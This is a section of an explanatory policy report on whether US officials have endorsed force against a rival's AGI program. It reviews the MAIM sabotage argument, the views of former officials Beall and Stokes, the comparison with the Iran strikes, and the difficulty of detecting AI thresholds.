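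## Has any senior official said a rival's AGI would justify force?

No serving president, vice president, cabinet member or White House adviser appears to have said publicly whether a rival's AGI would justify an attack. A limited search found no such statement, and the speeches and documents in earlier sections don't contain one. Former officials have discussed the idea publicly and disagree about it.

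### The argument for sabotage

The question arises because of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

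A government could start by spying on the project and secretly tampering with its training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers, and finally bomb them. The paper describes this as how states are likely to behave and denies that it advocates attacks.

A leader who ordered such an attack would need to believe that the rival was close to superintelligence and that intelligence agencies had learned this in time to act. The leader would also have to believe that the rival's success would give it lasting power over everyone else, or release an AI that nobody controls, so that waiting looked as dangerous as fighting. The attack would have to delay the project long enough to matter, and the rival's retaliation would have to do less harm than its success. Few American officials have publicly endorsed even the first of these beliefs, that a rival is close to superintelligence.

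Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash concluded in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a country would be more likely to attack to protect its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Sullivan and Feldman raise a similar choice in the first of their eight possible worlds.

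After RAND published a version of this research, the newsletter Import AI concluded from it that explaining AGI to leaders could make war more likely, because leaders who believe in very powerful AI are more likely to attack. By that reasoning, Trump's habit of dismissing talk of superintelligent machines makes an American attack less likely, but it does not change what Beijing believes.

### What the search found

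Two web searches and one news search for official reactions to *Superintelligence Strategy* found no comment on the paper by anyone in office. This suggests that no well-known statement exists. But the search terms named only Sacks, Vance and Kratsios, so the searches could easily have missed an answer at a congressional hearing or a remark by someone else, such as Hegseth or Rubio.

A commentary by Hu Xijin, a Chinese critic of Washington and retired newspaper editor with a large nationalist following, lends some support to this result. Hu (2026), in *If the US Military Strikes Chinese Data Centers, Hit Back at Targets on Its Soil*, responded to an American think tank's discussion of such strikes and wrote that American officials had not publicly speculated about such an extreme showdown. He was trying to show that the danger was real, so he had good reason to quote any official he knew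 had done so.

Officials might keep quiet even if they had discussed the idea. A public threat would alarm allies and invite China to threaten American data centers in return, and the United States has far more high-end computing to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts sabotage against any country that tries to dominate alone, and Trump's Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, so an official who endorsed the paper's reasoning would be conceding that China had a motive to attack American companies. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the argument to a general audience, suggests that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, but predicts that Xi or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly if the United States approached superintelligence.

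Officials' public silence is better evidence about whether the United States is trying to deter China than about whether it is secretly planning to use force. A threat can deter China only if China knows about it. If the United States has adopted the paper's strategy, it must have warned China privately or be counting on China to guess. It could send such a warning through the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, but neither government has said the channel would be used that way.

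### How Trump and Vance justified force against Iran

The Trump administration's statements on Iran show how it justifies force against a rival's technology that it has decided it can't accept. On 21 June 2025, American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump said the strikes were meant to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium and end the nuclear threat from the country he called the leading state sponsor of terrorism. Vance said the United States was at war with Iran's nuclear program, not with Iran. When the two countries went to war in early 2026, Trump again said that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, and also cited its missiles and the armed groups it supports.

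Trump and Vance named a capability, the nuclear weapon, along with the enrichment that could produce it. They drew a red line, that Iran must not get the weapon, and said the United States could not tolerate Iran crossing it. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said in May 2025 that the United States could not allow Iran even one percent of an enrichment capability. Statements about Chinese AI by sitting officials contain some of these elements, but none contains all three.

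| Statement about AI | Capability it names | Red line | Does it call the outcome intolerable? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | AI that would "threaten all of our people", not specified | None | By implication | Protect American AI and chips |
| Vance to Douthat, May 2025 | AI that could leave Americans "enslaved" | None | By implication | Don't pause alone |
| Vance to Beck, undated | New weapons and more accurate missiles | None | By implication | Stay ahead |
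| Trump, July 2025 | Adversaries' algorithms that control the planet | None | Yes | Win the race |
| Sacks, July 2025 | None | None | Yes, the consequences are "unthinkable" | Fewer regulations |
| Burgum, September 2025 | None | None | Yes, he calls losing the real existential threat | More electricity |

In Paris, Vance came closest to drawing a red line, but he didn't specify which capabilities he meant or what the United States would do if an adversary obtained them anyway. A red line needs both, so that the other side knows what would cross it and what would follow.

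The remedies resemble the Iranian case even less, since all of them are things the United States would do at home or with its own technology. At Davos, Sacks cited Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building US data centers as one example of overregulation, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

Officials also phrase the two goals differently. They said that Iran must not have a bomb at all, but they usually say that the United States must have more or better AI technology than China. That goal allows China to have very advanced AI as long as America's is better, and Trump has let Nvidia sell chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

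### Former officials who go further

Mark Beall, a former director of AI policy at the Pentagon, has described the stakes of AGI in much stronger terms than most serving officials. In a May 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he said AGI could mean "decisive and potentially permanent strategic advantage". He warned that as governments realized this, "the temptation for preemptive war may grow".

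Beall said he had heard whispers in war colleges and "shouts from Silicon Valley" in favor of solving the problem with physical strikes. He called talk of bombing data centers "irresponsible rhetoric" but said the idea was taking hold in capitals around the world. He also feared a war over Taiwan's chip factories, the assassination of leading scientists, and cyberattacks to corrupt training runs. He thought some countries might even threaten to release an AI that nobody controls, which he considered worse than any nuclear weapon.

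The military preparations he proposed were mainly defensive. He wanted the United States and Britain to deter attacks while AGI was being developed, and to prepare for commando raids, hypersonic missiles and attempts to kill researchers. He also wanted strict export controls and faster use of AI by the armed forces. But he thought nobody, including the US government, knew how to build advanced AI that people could reliably steer, so he called for a "grand bargain" with China, including a treaty on AGI.

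He repeated much of this to a House committee on 25 June, four days after the strikes on Iran. He distinguished a commercial and military race, which he thought America could win, from a race to superintelligence that could be "only survived" (Beall's testimony, 2025). If any nation built superintelligence under present conditions, he said, the world could face an "existential crisis". He included hostile governments in that warning, but he described a danger to humanity that came partly from the machines themselves. He compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, in which both superpowers stepped back, and suggested a narrow deal with Beijing if the two sides could verify it. He did not call for attacking a Chinese program in his prepared testimony.

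Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, has come closer to supporting force. His report for the Center for a New American Security, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), recommends that the US government run an exercise to work out when and how it might try to keep China from getting AGI. He thinks the United States should be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

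The report's summary doesn't mention bombing, but press accounts say the report does. According to Huaqiao's *US Think Tank Proposes 'Military Strikes' on Chinese Data Centers* (2026), a Chinese-language article, Stokes listed diplomatic, espionage, cyber and physical measures, including strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China had finished it. He said at an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

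Stokes speaks for neither Obama nor Trump, but a hurried reader could take the proposal for a hint of government policy because the headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, mentions Stokes's old job. Stokes acknowledged that strikes could start a full-scale war between the United States and China. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, thought that attacking data centers over how China might one day use them would be extremely reckless.

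Beall and Stokes show that an official's view of the stakes doesn't determine whether they would support force. Beall thinks AGI could bring permanent advantage, but he condemns talk of bombing and wants a treaty. Stokes wants the government to study strikes, even though he writes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. So officials might believe that a Chinese lead would be decisive and still never threaten China over it.

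### Why Iran may be the wrong comparison

China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, whereas Iran had none when the United States attacked it, so American officials have a strong reason not to threaten China, however dangerous they think its AI is. Hu's column shows how an attack could escalate. Hu, who doesn't speak for Beijing, wanted China to treat an attack as a declaration of war, hit American bases and data centers in Asia, and fire conventionally armed intercontinental missiles at the United States itself. American commanders might not be able to tell before impact that those missiles weren't nuclear. Hu also used the episode to argue that China should pass 1,000 warheads as soon as possible.

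A strike on Chinese AI would also be harder to carry out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, partly because there are too many targets to destroy without nuclear weapons. Bombing a few data centers is possible, as Iran showed when it hit Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But a company can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, and its engineers would still know how to build another model. Sabotaging a single training run might require less destruction, but it would probably cause a shorter delay.

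It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, and by the spring of 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent. Even then, Trump rejected his own intelligence agencies' judgment that Iran wasn't building a bomb. AGI has no comparable threshold. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even superintelligence has no discrete threshold, and that the gap between American and Chinese abilities matters instead. It suggests that if the United States pulled far enough ahead, Beijing would fear losing its status as a great power, or the Communist Party losing control of China.

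A government would also have to detect that gap from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges. Satellite photos of a data center don't show whether its computers are running a chatbot or automating AI research. An official who announced a red line might not know when China had crossed it, and might attack too early or too late.

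Secrecy makes the absence of public statements even harder to interpret. NSM-25 had a classified annex on adversaries' use of AI, and according to Briefly, Sullivan's 2022 planning exercise considered an AI race that led to "real wars". Neither fact shows that officials considered attacking a Chinese laboratory. But governments often hide sabotage even after it happens. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted creating Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010.

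American officials have considered a preventive attack on China before. In 1963 and 1964, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations secretly studied ways to destroy China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet Union. Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Historians learned most of the details decades later from declassified documents, so a search of officials' public statements then would have missed nearly all of these deliberations.
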